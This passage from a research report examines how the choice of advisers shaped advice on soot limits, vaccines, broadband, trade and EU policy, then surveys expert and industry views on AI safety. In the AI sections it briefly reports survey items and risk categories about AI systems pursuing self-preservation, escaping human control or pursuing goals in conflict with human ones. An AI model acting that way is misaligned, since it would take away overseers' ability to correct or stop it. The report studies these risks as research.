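The two sides were therefore arguing partly about how much proof the EPA needed. Science alone can't settle that, and the law requires the agency to leave "an adequate margin of safety". Two committees can report the same studies accurately and still give different advice because one requires more proof than the other.

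Wheeler kept the annual limit at 12 in December 2020. When he proposed this, he agreed with the committee members who doubted the studies, and he gave little weight to the estimates of deaths. He also ruled out a looser limit, partly because no member of CASAC supported one. The committee was divided and he had largely chosen it, but it still made a looser limit harder for him to defend.

The EPA estimated that soot would cause 16,000 to 17,000 deaths a year from one kind of heart disease in 47 urban areas if their air just met the existing limits. Lowering the annual limit to 9 micrograms per cubic meter would reduce such risks by 21 to 27%. That comes to roughly 3,400 to 4,600 fewer deaths a year, if the members who treated the link between soot and deaths as causal were right.

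### The new committee's advice in 2022

In June 2021, under President Biden, the EPA announced that it would reconsider Wheeler's decision. Its new head, Michael Regan, appointed five new members to CASAC and kept Frampton and James Boylan, an air quality manager for the state of Georgia. Sheppard became chair. Regan also restored a specialist panel, made up of the seven members and fourteen consultants.

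In March 2022, all seven members agreed that the annual limit of 12 did not protect public health. A majority recommended 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11, according to a summary in *RAQPAC Notes* (2022) from H-GAC, a regional council in Texas. The majority also wanted to cut the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30, while the minority would have kept it. The committee finished its work only nine months after Regan announced the review, according to *EPA panel backs tighter soot standards* (Reilly, 2022). Its members complained about the rushed schedule, as the dismissed panel had complained about Pruitt's.

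The exact number of votes that changed is unclear. In *Update on Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee PM and Ozone NAAQS Reviews* (Allen, 2022), a member of Regan's specialist panel wrote that six of the seven members in 2019 had ignored the EPA staff's conclusions. But the 2019 letter refers to "other members" who wanted a lower limit, so at least two members must have wanted one.

Boylan and Frampton served on both committees, and both supported a lower limit in 2022. If they were the members who already wanted one in 2019, replacing the other five could account for the whole shift. If either wanted to keep the limit at 12 in 2019, something other than replacement changed his view.

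The EPA set the annual limit at 9 in 2024, in the middle of the majority's range and below the minority's. After President Trump returned to office, the agency asked a federal appeals court to throw out the new limit. The court upheld it on June 26, 2026 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). In July, another court gave the EPA until February 6, 2027 to identify the areas that violate the limit (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*). In August, industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review the appeals court's decision, arguing that the EPA had skipped a "thorough review" of the science (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

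### Whether new studies explain the change

The 2022 committee had evidence the 2019 committee did not have. EPA staff had written a supplement on newer studies, some of which used statistical methods designed to distinguish causation from association. CASAC wrote that these methods could reduce some of the uncertainties the previous committee had raised.

But the dismissed scientists had recommended 8 to 10 in 2019 without the supplement, the same range that the majority recommended with it in 2022. The newer studies seem to have made little difference to the range that experts with this outlook recommended. Evidence on low exposures was also available in 2019. EPA cites a 2017 study, part of research on nearly 61 million people in the Medicare insurance programme, that found the association among people whose long-term exposure was below 12. A 2016 study found it below 10.

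Cox or some of his colleagues might have changed their minds after reading the supplement, because the newer methods addressed their main objection. New studies could therefore explain part of the difference between CASAC's advice in 2019 and in 2022, but not why CASAC and the dismissed scientists disagreed within the same three months of 2019.

That disagreement could have come from differences in expertise rather than interests. CASAC had said it needed more epidemiologists, toxicologists and experts in human clinical studies, and the dismissed panel had them. The dismissed scientists may also have been unrepresentative, because the EPA had formed their panel under President Obama and those who felt strongly were probably the most likely to attend a meeting the government had not asked for.

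The 2022 committee and its consultants were not independent of the dismissed panel either. At least six of the twenty-one, including Sheppard, had signed the panel's protest letter in December 2018, which endorsed the assumption that there is no safe threshold for exposure to fine particles. Regan could therefore predict much of their advice, just as Pruitt could predict that Cox would be sceptical. The 2019 and 2022 recommendations match partly because some of the same people made both.

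The episode is strong evidence that the choice of advisers changed the advice. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of industry ties, because Pruitt and Wheeler changed the committee's expertise, its chair and its share of state officials at the same time.

### The federal vaccine committee

In June 2025, Health Secretary Kennedy overhauled the federal vaccine committee more completely, dismissing every member at once. He accused the old committee of persistent conflicts of interest with vaccine makers. His appointees first met about two weeks later and made several changes over the next six months.

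| Meeting | New advice | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Use only flu vaccines that do not contain the preservative thimerosal | 5 to 1, with 1 abstention |
| September 2025 | Give children under four separate vaccines for chickenpox and for measles, mumps and rubella, not the combined one | 8 to 3, with 1 abstention |
| September 2025 | Let individuals decide about COVID vaccines after weighing the risks and benefits, usually with a health professional | 12 to 0 |
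| December 2025 | Let parents decide with a health professional whether a newborn gets the hepatitis B vaccine, if the mother has tested negative | 8 to 3 |

The hepatitis B vote is the clearest reversal. The committee had recommended vaccinating all infants since 1991, and evidence on the vaccine's safety had changed little. Under the new advice, babies who did not get a dose at birth should wait until at least two months of age.

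The COVID vote is weaker evidence. Kennedy had already withdrawn the government's recommendation for healthy children and pregnant women in May 2025, before he dismissed the committee. The old committee's working group had also been leaning towards limiting the vaccine to people at higher risk. The former members might have narrowed the advice too, though perhaps not as far.

The thimerosal vote depended on a change of agenda, because the old committee had no plans to vote on the preservative. Health agencies had long considered it safe, and few flu vaccines still contained it. At the June meeting, a former leader of Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to run, gave the presentation on thimerosal. Comparing only the two committees' votes would miss the change of agenda.

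The new members didn't vote as a bloc. They kept the advice that nearly everyone over six months old should get a flu vaccine, and they recommended a new antibody that protects infants against the respiratory virus RSV. In September they split six to six on a proposal to require a prescription for COVID vaccines, so it failed.

Professional societies mostly kept to the earlier advice. In August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, which recommended COVID vaccines for all children aged 6 to 23 months. After the December vote, it continued to recommend hepatitis B vaccination at birth for all healthy newborns. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists still recommended COVID vaccines during pregnancy.

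These societies serve as a comparison group, as the dismissed scientists did for air pollution. They had access to the same studies in the same months and reached different conclusions. But they are not neutral. The pediatricians' academy was suing Kennedy over vaccine policy, and it accepts donations from vaccine makers, as he has pointed out.

Kennedy changed the committee's outlook by choosing new members, and its advice generally became less favourable to vaccine makers. The episode shows that an official can reverse decades-old advice within six months this way, at least until a court intervenes, as one did in March 2026. Because Kennedy did not add industry seats, the episode cannot show whether company employees would give different advice. It also does not show that industry ties had biased the old committee.

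### The lead-poisoning committee

An earlier dispute was mainly about industry ties. In 2002, an advisory committee on childhood lead poisoning was preparing to consider lowering the official level of concern from 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The Department of Health and Human Services rejected several academic researchers whom its own scientists had proposed or wanted to keep. It considered or appointed others with links to the lead industry, including one who had served as an expert for the industry in a lawsuit.

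The committee left the level at 10. The government moved to a threshold of 5 in 2012, on the advice of a later committee.

The 2002 appointments did not necessarily delay the change by ten years. The level had stood at 10 since 1991, so the appointments did not reverse any earlier advice. Evidence of harm below 10 also grew considerably after 2002, including a 2003 study that one of the rejected researchers helped to write. Unlike the dismissed air pollution panel, the rejected candidates did not meet and publish their own advice. The case shows that officials may consider industry ties when they appoint advisers, but it provides little evidence on how much those ties changed the result.

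### How large the effects are and who causes them

These changes are much larger than the difference among drug advisers, where members with financial ties were perhaps eight percentage points more likely to support a drug. On air pollution, the committee went from being split over whether to change the limit to unanimously supporting a lower one, with most members favouring a cut of between a sixth and a third. On hepatitis B, the advice changed from vaccinating all babies at birth to letting most parents choose.

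One reason for the difference is that an official who replaces a committee can choose people for their known views and replace most of the members at once. A consulting contract may only slightly change the advice someone would have given anyway. The replacement cases probably also exaggerate the usual effect of new members, because people study them when an official wanted a change and the advice became controversial. Researchers rarely notice when a few members leave at the end of their terms and the advice stays the same.

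Different advice does not always change policy. The head of the EPA both appoints CASAC and sets the limit, so Wheeler might have kept the limit at 12 and Regan might have lowered it whatever their committees advised. A sympathetic committee is still useful to an official because courts have often given CASAC's advice considerable weight. In their 2020 article, the dismissed scientists asked whether judges would still do so after the EPA removed its specialists.

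The dismissed panel had also recommended, in its 2018 letter, that the EPA never replace all of CASAC's members at once and that only a minority leave in any year. Regan replaced five of the seven members anyway. Two of the people he chose, Sheppard and the atmospheric scientist Judith Chow, had signed that letter.

In March 2026, the EPA's current head, Lee Zeldin, announced another new committee. Cox is chair again, and the Texas toxicologist Sabine Lange, who served with him in 2019, has returned. One other member works for the steelmaker Nucor, and another for Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black. The limit of 9 affects both companies, and the EPA has told the courts that it wants to replace that limit. If the EPA asks this committee for advice, Cox and Lange will have to judge the newer studies that their successors found persuasive.

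## Committees with an industry majority in telecoms, trade and the European Union

Company staff have no vote on the drug committees, and they have been a minority on the air pollution committee. Companies and their trade associations have held most of the seats on some other bodies, including a US panel on broadband, the committees that advise American trade negotiators, and many of the European Commission's expert groups. If industry members change advice, the effect should be largest on bodies like these. But it is also hard to measure, because researchers have almost nobody to compare the industry members with when a committee has almost no outsiders.

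### The broadband committee

In 2017, Ajit Pai, the new chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), created the Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee to recommend ways of building high-speed internet networks faster. Its tasks included writing model codes, which are draft laws that cities and states can adopt. The main practical question was 5G, a wireless technology that needs millions of small antennas, many of them on poles and land that cities own. Telecom companies wanted cities to issue permits faster and charge lower fees.

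Sixty-four city and state officials were candidates for the FCC's broadband advisory committee, according to records obtained for the Center for Public Integrity's *FCC packs broadband advisory group with big telecom firms, trade groups* (2017). The FCC initially chose two of them and later added a third. More than three quarters of the 30 seats went to members the Center classed as business-friendly. Most of these members came from companies such as AT&T, Comcast and Sprint, but the Center also counted scholars from free-market think tanks, so company employees held a somewhat smaller share of the seats. Three of the 24 members of the working group that drafted the model code for cities came from local government.

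Pai said the membership was diverse, though most of his examples came from different parts of the telecoms industry. One of his advisers, Nick Degani, told the committee that the FCC had not wanted cities that needed a blueprint to help design one. That would be a reasonable argument for leaving out inexperienced officials, but the FCC also turned down Gary Carter, who ran one of the country's oldest city-owned networks, in Santa Monica.

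Sam Liccardo, the mayor of San Jose and vice chair of the working group on cities, resigned in January 2018. According to the letter quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he had known when he joined that the panel favoured industry but had hoped to do constructive work anyway. Benton Institute's *San Jose mayor quits FCC's Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee* reports that he objected to a draft state law he thought would "steamroll cities". Raw Story's *San Jose mayor quits Trump broadband panel* (2018) reports his complaint that "industry rewrites" at "the 11th hour" pushed earlier work aside. New York City's chief technology officer, Miguel Gamiño, also resigned. In a letter quoted in Vice's *Ajit Pai's Broadband Advisory Panel Plagued by Corruption Accusations*, he blamed the panel's membership and the format of its meetings for skewing the drafts towards industry's priorities.

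The rewrites are the best evidence that industry members changed the advice. Pai chose the committee's charge and members, and those choices can explain why the whole committee leaned towards industry. They do not by themselves explain why the text changed, because the committee he chose produced both versions. If Liccardo's account is right, some members changed the text to suit the companies. But he was on the losing side, and the earlier text might have had faults that he did not mention. The resignations removed two of the people most likely to write a dissent.

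The committee's advice did not suit every industry. In December 2018, it recommended taxing websites and subscription services such as Netflix to pay for rural broadband, according to *FCC Panel Recommends Taxing Websites* (Dampier, 2018), a post on a blog critical of the telecoms companies. Much of the money would have gone to companies like those on the committee. Google had a seat, but network companies had many more. Counting Google and AT&T together as "industry" would have missed the main conflict of interest on this question.

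Some of the committee's ideas became binding, though its model codes remained voluntary. In August 2018, the FCC adopted a rule that lets a company attaching equipment to a utility pole move its rivals' wires itself, as the committee had recommended. The next month, it limited the fees cities could charge for small antennas and how long they could take to decide on permits. But the FCC might have adopted similar rules without the committee, since it had opened its proceedings on poles and antennas in April 2017, the month the committee first met.

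In 2019, Pai appointed a new committee with more people from state and local bodies, including the head of the Georgia Municipal Association and a city attorney from Florida, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its three working groups covered disaster recovery, investment in low-income communities and job training, as Next TV's *FCC's Broadband Advisory Committee Names New Members* reports. Because both the members and the questions changed, comparing the two committees' recommendations would reveal little about the effect of either change.

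### Trade advisers

The industry majority among US trade advisers is partly deliberate. Congress created the advisory system in the Trade Act of 1974 so that trade policy would "adequately reflect U.S. commercial and economic interests", according to a March 2026 Federal Register notice. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit declined to review the lack of public health members on the industry committees. The government has renewed these committees until 2030.

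Two separate counts found that about 85% of U.S. trade advisers came from business. Pacific Standard's *The Corporate Interests That Are Controlling U.S. Trade Policy* cites a Washington Post count in which 480 of 566 advisers came from companies or trade associations. *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023), a press release from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, reports a later count of 84%.

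The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Voice of Business* replies that only a small minority of the 14 members of the most senior committee came from business and agriculture. Both claims can be true. The campaigners themselves reported that new appointments by the Biden administration had given the senior committee a non-corporate majority for the first time in almost fifty years. Most of the other committees remained largely corporate. The Chamber also points out that the industry committees must balance companies of different sizes and perspectives, but this does not balance industry with everyone else.

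Advisers can read confidential negotiating texts and ask for changes. In 2015, they had better access to the draft Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, than members of Congress did. Lawmakers could see only one part of it per visit, in a basement room of the Capitol, and could not bring most of their aides or keep notes, according to The Intercept (2015).

The advisory committees also publish a report on each finished agreement, which allows a rough comparison. In their December 2015 reports on the Partnership, most of the industry committees supported it, while the Labor Advisory Committee, made up of union leaders, opposed it. Because they were judging the same agreement for the same government, the difference is good evidence that membership changes advice when members openly represent an interest. It doesn't show which side was right, since an agreement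 can be good for exporters and bad for some workers.

It is much harder to tell whether the advisers changed the government's negotiating positions. Members of the industry committees must sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the International Trade Administration, so outsiders cannot normally compare a company's comments on a draft with the next version. Even if a draft changed in the companies' favour, the negotiators might have planned the change anyway. Seat counts show only who had the opportunity to influence the texts.

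### Expert groups in the European Union

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had more than 800 expert groups in 2017 and about 660 in early 2025, along with 460 sub-groups. Some contain only national officials, while others, including a group on AI appointed in 2018, draw members from companies, charities, unions and universities.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined ten expert groups it considered politically important. Corporate interests made up 70% of the stakeholders, compared with 13% for non-governmental organisations and 2.5% for trade unions. Five of the ten groups had a corporate majority, and three of the other five were supposed to consist only of independent experts. In a working group on the future of the car industry, 51 of the 61 members directly represented companies. The Observatory acknowledges that these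 figures do not describe expert groups in general.

*Interest group access to Commission expert groups varies substantially across policy areas* (Vikberg, 2020) covers all 223 Commission expert groups that had interest groups as members. Vikberg separated "specific" interests, such as business associations, from "diffuse" ones, such as environmental organisations, and found that specific interests predominated in most expert groups. But he counted trade unions as specific interests because they have a clear role in production, so his figures do not measure business's share alone. Diffuse interests had a larger presence in expert groups on civil rights, social policy and regional policy. They were also better represented where the public can easily see who gains, as with farm subsidies, perhaps because the Commission wants to avoid opposition.

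A committee can have a business majority even if the Commission does not favour business when choosing members. If, for example, 80% of the organisations lobbying in Brussels represented companies, and every organisation had the same chance of a seat, business would hold eight seats out of ten on average. *Biased access* (Rasmussen and Gross, 2014) matched the EU's register of interest groups with the membership of its advisory committees, and found that business dominated the committees but was not generally favoured in selection. Organisations that operated across Europe had an advantage, especially on permanent committees.

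Chalmers (2013), in *Getting a seat at the table*, found from data on over 800 expert groups and nearly 3,000 organisations that membership depended largely on superior resources. Inviting everyone to apply may therefore do little for balance if companies can afford to send more people. A government that wanted more consumer groups on a panel might have to pay for their time.

### The 2016 rules

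In 2014, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry into the expert groups. Her office investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The same year, the European Parliament proposed freezing the groups' budget because of concerns about balance and secrecy.

The Commission replaced its rules in May 2016, while the inquiry was under way. It now normally has to advertise for members, and organisations must join the EU's lobbying register to get a seat. Independent experts must publish declarations of interests. Minutes must be "meaningful and complete". Groups still try to reach consensus, but if they vote, members who voted against a report or abstained can attach their reasons to it.

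The rules are less detailed on balance. O'Reilly thought a group was balanced if its members together had the kinds of expertise its task required, which need not mean equal numbers from each side. She regretted that the Commission had not defined the term. The Commission has to aim for balance only "as far as possible", according to the European Ombudsman's closing decision of November 2017, which otherwise called the reform commendable. The Parliament wanted more, and in February 2017 it adopted, by 663 votes to 16, a resolution calling for effective reform, according to Parltrack. Its budget committee had proposed, among other things, giving under-represented interests extra weight in votes when a group could not be balanced. That would have had a limited effect, because most expert groups rarely vote.

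The evidence that the reform increased transparency is stronger than the evidence that it changed who sat on the groups. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 97% of the relevant members had joined the lobbying register. But it counted the seats less than two months after the deadline for applying the rules, and had no earlier count of the same ten groups for comparison. Vikberg's study, published four years after the reform, found that specific interests still predominated, but it did not compare the groups before and after.

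O'Reilly returned to the subject in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups*, published in February 2025, this time looking mainly at transparency. The Commission had recorded 178 meetings open to the public, in person or online, since December 2017, or about one for every six groups and sub-groups. The rules set no deadlines for publishing documents, and the minutes of one business advisory group left out individual members' positions. In its *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, the Commission argued that the groups' work requires mutual trust, so experts should be able to contribute freely in closed discussions. The Commission also does not tell groups how it has used their advice.

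These gaps make it hard to tell whether a group's corporate members changed its advice. The Commission also chooses the question each group addresses. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the mandates of groups on tax avoidance stressed avoiding extra burdens on banks and double taxation of companies. Tax campaigners given the same mandate might also have had to spend much of their time on those concerns.

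### What companies gain from a seat

A 1980 study by Useem, summarised in Who Rules America's *The Corporate Community, Nonprofit Organizations, and Federal Advisory Committees*, found that corporate members of US advisory committees in 1976 were more likely than other business executives to sit on several companies' boards and to belong to policy-planning organisations. Committees may therefore hear more from people who speak for large companies in general than from specialists in one firm.

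A committee seat is also only one way for a company to inform the government. Lee and You traced the careers of officials at the US trade negotiator's office in *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors*. When a company was connected to one of these officials, it spent less on lobbying and took less part in the office's advisory committees. Lee and You argue that such officials already have the technical and legal knowledge the company would otherwise have to supply. If so, removing a company from a committee may not reduce its influence much, and the best-connected companies may not appear on the membership list.

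Committee seats could be valuable to a company's shareholders, but the closest evidence concerns private meetings. The Cato Institute's *All the President's Friends* summarises research on 2,286 White House meetings between company executives and federal officials, which were followed by gains in the companies' share prices. Firms that gave more to President Obama's campaigns, spent more on lobbying or held more government contracts were more likely to get meetings. A company on an advisory committee usually shares the room with its competitors, so the gains from private meetings may overstate what a seat is worth.

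### Safety advice from aviation companies

In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Drone Advisory Committee, with the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel as its chair. According to EPIC, the committee neglected privacy. Companies using their seats to control the agenda could explain this omission, but the FAA's view of its own powers could explain it equally well. The agency had left privacy out of its 2016 rule on small drones because it considered the subject outside its job of regulating safety.

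Later events also tested industry's advice in aviation. In 1996, a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 near New York, killing all 230 people on board. The FAA asked two working groups, in which aircraft makers and airlines had a large role, whether airliners should fill the empty space in their tanks with nitrogen to prevent explosions. The groups reported in 1998 and 2001 that the available systems were impractical or too expensive. FAA engineers then built a simpler system, and in 2008 the agency required airlines to reduce the risk of tank explosions. The companies may have been right about the systems they examined, but following their advice would have left the tanks without a protection that proved practical.

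Companies have also supported demanding safety measures. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied accidents, chose measures to prevent them, and asked its members to adopt them voluntarily. The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, and credits the team along with newer aircraft and regulations. The team was not a pure industry panel, and accidents might have become rarer without it. But its members had strong reasons to take the work seriously, since a crash costs an airline money and can frighten passengers away from its competitors too. They could also check their advice against a long public record of accidents.

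## What surveys and document studies show about industry and AI safety advice

How giving companies more seats changes a panel's advice depends partly on how much company staff and outside experts disagree about AI rules, and on which points. If the two groups wanted the same rules, the extra seats would change the advice only through what the new members knew. Researchers can partly measure the disagreement using surveys and the letters that companies, universities and campaigners send to governments.

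### Experts in companies and universities

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, conducted in the summer and autumn of 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, which 53% of all the experts doubted. Pew had too few respondents from nonprofits to report their answers separately.

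A gap of 21 percentage points is large for a survey but would not greatly change a panel. If a government picked ten of the university experts at random, about six would lack confidence in companies. Replacing half of the ten with company experts would lower that number to about five. The effect could be larger, because governments often appoint executives, who probably trust companies more than the researchers who speak at conferences do. Pew asked about confidence in companies, not about particular rules, and an expert who distrusts companies may still oppose a licensing law because she distrusts the government too.

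Other characteristics may matter as much as the employer. Among the experts, 53% of men but only 30% of women were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI. Overall, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of US adults, and the experts were less than half as likely to be very worried about job losses. Even a panel of professors with no industry members could be much less worried about AI than the people it is meant to protect.

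A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked directly about catastrophic risks. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

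| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

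Academics and industry professionals gave similar answers, and on some statements the academics were less worried. Safety researchers' answers differed from those of both groups. The samples are tiny. The percentages Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, which would mean 57 academics, 14 industry professionals and 8 safety researchers. With so few people, chance could easily produce the gap of 0.30 between academics and industry on whether the risks are overstated, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap of 1.70 between academics and safety researchers. However, most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship programme, so they may not be typical of their field.

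Field also found that 70% of academics had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. If these results hold more widely, replacing company engineers with ordinary machine learning professors would do little to change a panel's view of catastrophic risk, while adding safety specialists from any employer would change it more.

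The most recent of the three surveys cannot settle how industry affects AI safety advice. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Nine of the experts worked for frontier AI companies, 30 for other companies and 102 for universities. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, most responsible for addressing the risks.

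Saeri and colleagues report these answers only for the experts as a whole, not by employer. Nine came from frontier companies, too few for a precise comparison. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. This process may have narrowed any differences between people from different employers, as discussion might on a real committee.

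### Divisions within the industry

"Industry" covers companies with very different stakes in AI rules. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies describe AI risks, examined 200 of the world's largest companies by market value and found that 186 were deployers, meaning they use AI in their own business, and that most did not develop it. A bank that uses AI, for example, may want the developer to test its models thoroughly, since the bank could suffer if the models fail.

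Companies set out their positions in early 2025, when the White House asked for public comments on a national AI Action Plan. The White House published 10,068 responses, and Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely for *The People Have Spoken*. The table lists some of the requests they describe.

| Part of the industry | Company | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | OpenAI | Federal law that overrides state AI laws |
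| Frontier developer | Anthropic | Compulsory tests for national security risks, and tighter export controls on computing hardware and some models |
| Frontier developer | Meta | Federal law that overrides state AI laws, and no export controls on openly released models |
| Business technology | IBM | Separate duties for developers and deployers, with controls on the riskiest uses |
| Chip maker | Intel | Rules based on international standards, and security features built into hardware |
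| Investor | Andreessen Horowitz | Punishment for harmful uses, but no rules based on "speculative fear" |
| Deployer | Johnson & Johnson | Voluntary standards |
| Deployer | JPMorgan Chase | Standards developed jointly by companies and other groups |

Many of these requests match the business of the company that made them. Intel sells hardware that could provide the security features it recommended. Venture capital firms, which opposed regulation most strongly, own shares in start-ups, the companies least able to afford lawyers. One of these firms, True Ventures, called state requirements to assess the impact of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". IBM proposed controls on particular uses of AI, which might shift more of the burden to deployers. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described such a shift as one of the aims of AI developers. A panel with both developers and deployers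 would include someone with a reason to object.

Advice can match a company's interests and still be right. Anthropic's request for compulsory testing is harder to attribute to short-term profit, although such tests might also burden smaller competitors. Carvão and colleagues name Anthropic as the notable exception in an industry that rarely argued for safety measures. Anthropic also asked for more regulation than some academic bodies, such as the Association of American Universities, which stressed American competitiveness and urged closer cooperation between universities and industry. A government that replaced an Anthropic employee with a representative of that association might get weaker safety advice.

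Companies across the industry agreed that federal law should override state AI laws, so that they would not have to comply with as many as fifty sets of rules. Civil society groups were more willing to let states experiment. Appointing people from eight different AI companies would therefore not balance a panel on this question.

These positions concerned a broad national plan, not the details of a bill, and companies may have changed them since. Carvão, who classes IBM among the "responsible AI advocates", is a former IBM executive and now invests in start-ups.

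Companies also differ in which dangers they recognise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed companies' policies for managing severe risks. The policy of Nvidia, which makes AI chips and develops models, covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and large-scale discrimination. It left out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and AI systems doing AI research on their own, so an adviser who relied on Nvidia's list would miss both dangers.

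### Comments to the federal government

How industry compares with everyone else in the thousands of other responses to the Action Plan depends on who counts as industry. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to classify all 10,068 responses. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society". The last group included members of the public and human rights organisations, but also JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and the US Chamber of Commerce, so averages for these groups can't show how industry differs from civil society in the usual sense. The close reading of 45 responses is more useful because it names each organisation.

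*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the responses with those in the finished plan. Individuals wrote mainly about the effects of AI on their lives, while companies, academics and other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

This could mean that companies influenced the plan, but they and the government may simply have wanted the same things. President Trump had ordered the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI in January 2025, before the White House asked for comments. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, point out that agreement between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish regulatory capture.

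*Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and found that the kinds of respondents varied greatly with how the government designed and publicised them. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses, companies 24% and nonprofit organisations 14%. A count of opinions in such a consultation may not reflect the views of the wider public.

Tran and colleagues asked a narrower question about what kinds of evidence different groups give to regulators. They found little sign that companies overwhelm officials with references. In comments of equal length, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited laws and court cases at more than three times the business rate, but their use of research was not reliably different. Replacing a company's engineer with someone from its trade association might therefore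 bring a panel more legal argument without more science.

The organisations that relied heavily on their own work came from every sector. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own material: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. A limit on industry seats would not affect most of them. The quality of the research they cited may have differed between sectors. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this as a lead for further study, since it rests on only 117 citations by businesses.

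The study excluded more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, so it describes organised groups better than the public. It also didn't examine whether officials used the evidence. Other research suggests they often don't use it. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

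### Reports by state AI committees

Reports from state committees give more direct evidence about advice. When *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, July 2026) was written, 31 US states had set up a committee on AI and 18 of these had published a report. The study analysed all 18 reports. The researchers work in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use and are affected by computers, and one belongs to the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

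They first identified nine areas that the committees discussed, such as health, education and government services. For each area, they gave every report one score for benefits and another for risks. A report scored 0 if it left the subject out, 1 if it mentioned it briefly and 2 if it discussed it in substance, for example with a definition, several examples or recommendations. The highest possible total for an area was therefore 36.

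The committees gave more attention to benefits than to risks. In government services, benefits scored 30 out of 36 and risks scored 21. In health, the scores were 23 and 17. The committees described several benefits of AI for farming but no risks. Across all states and areas, a statistical test of the paired scores found that chance was very unlikely to explain the difference.

Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. They counted a risk if a report mentioned it at all.

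| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
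| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups of people | 17% | 50% |

The paper's table gives the share of state reports that mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as 16%, but its text gives 13%. The correct count is probably three of the 18 reports, or 16.7%, because the table often rounds down and no whole number of reports comes to 13%. On either figure, the committees mentioned these dangers far less often than researchers did.

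None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, which is the most striking result. If each report had independently had a 48% chance of mentioning it, the chance of this happening would be about one in 130,000. Some of the smaller differences are less certain, because the study used a lenient threshold for significance and tested 24 categories.

Companies had access to some of these committees. New Jersey's task force named 35 outside contributors. Migineishvili and colleagues count 19 from industry (including people from Microsoft and start-ups), 11 from universities and three from civic groups, but do not explain the other two. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google as well as from government representatives. In its report, New Jersey's task force urged the state to adopt generative AI quickly, arguing that waiting would make adoption harder.

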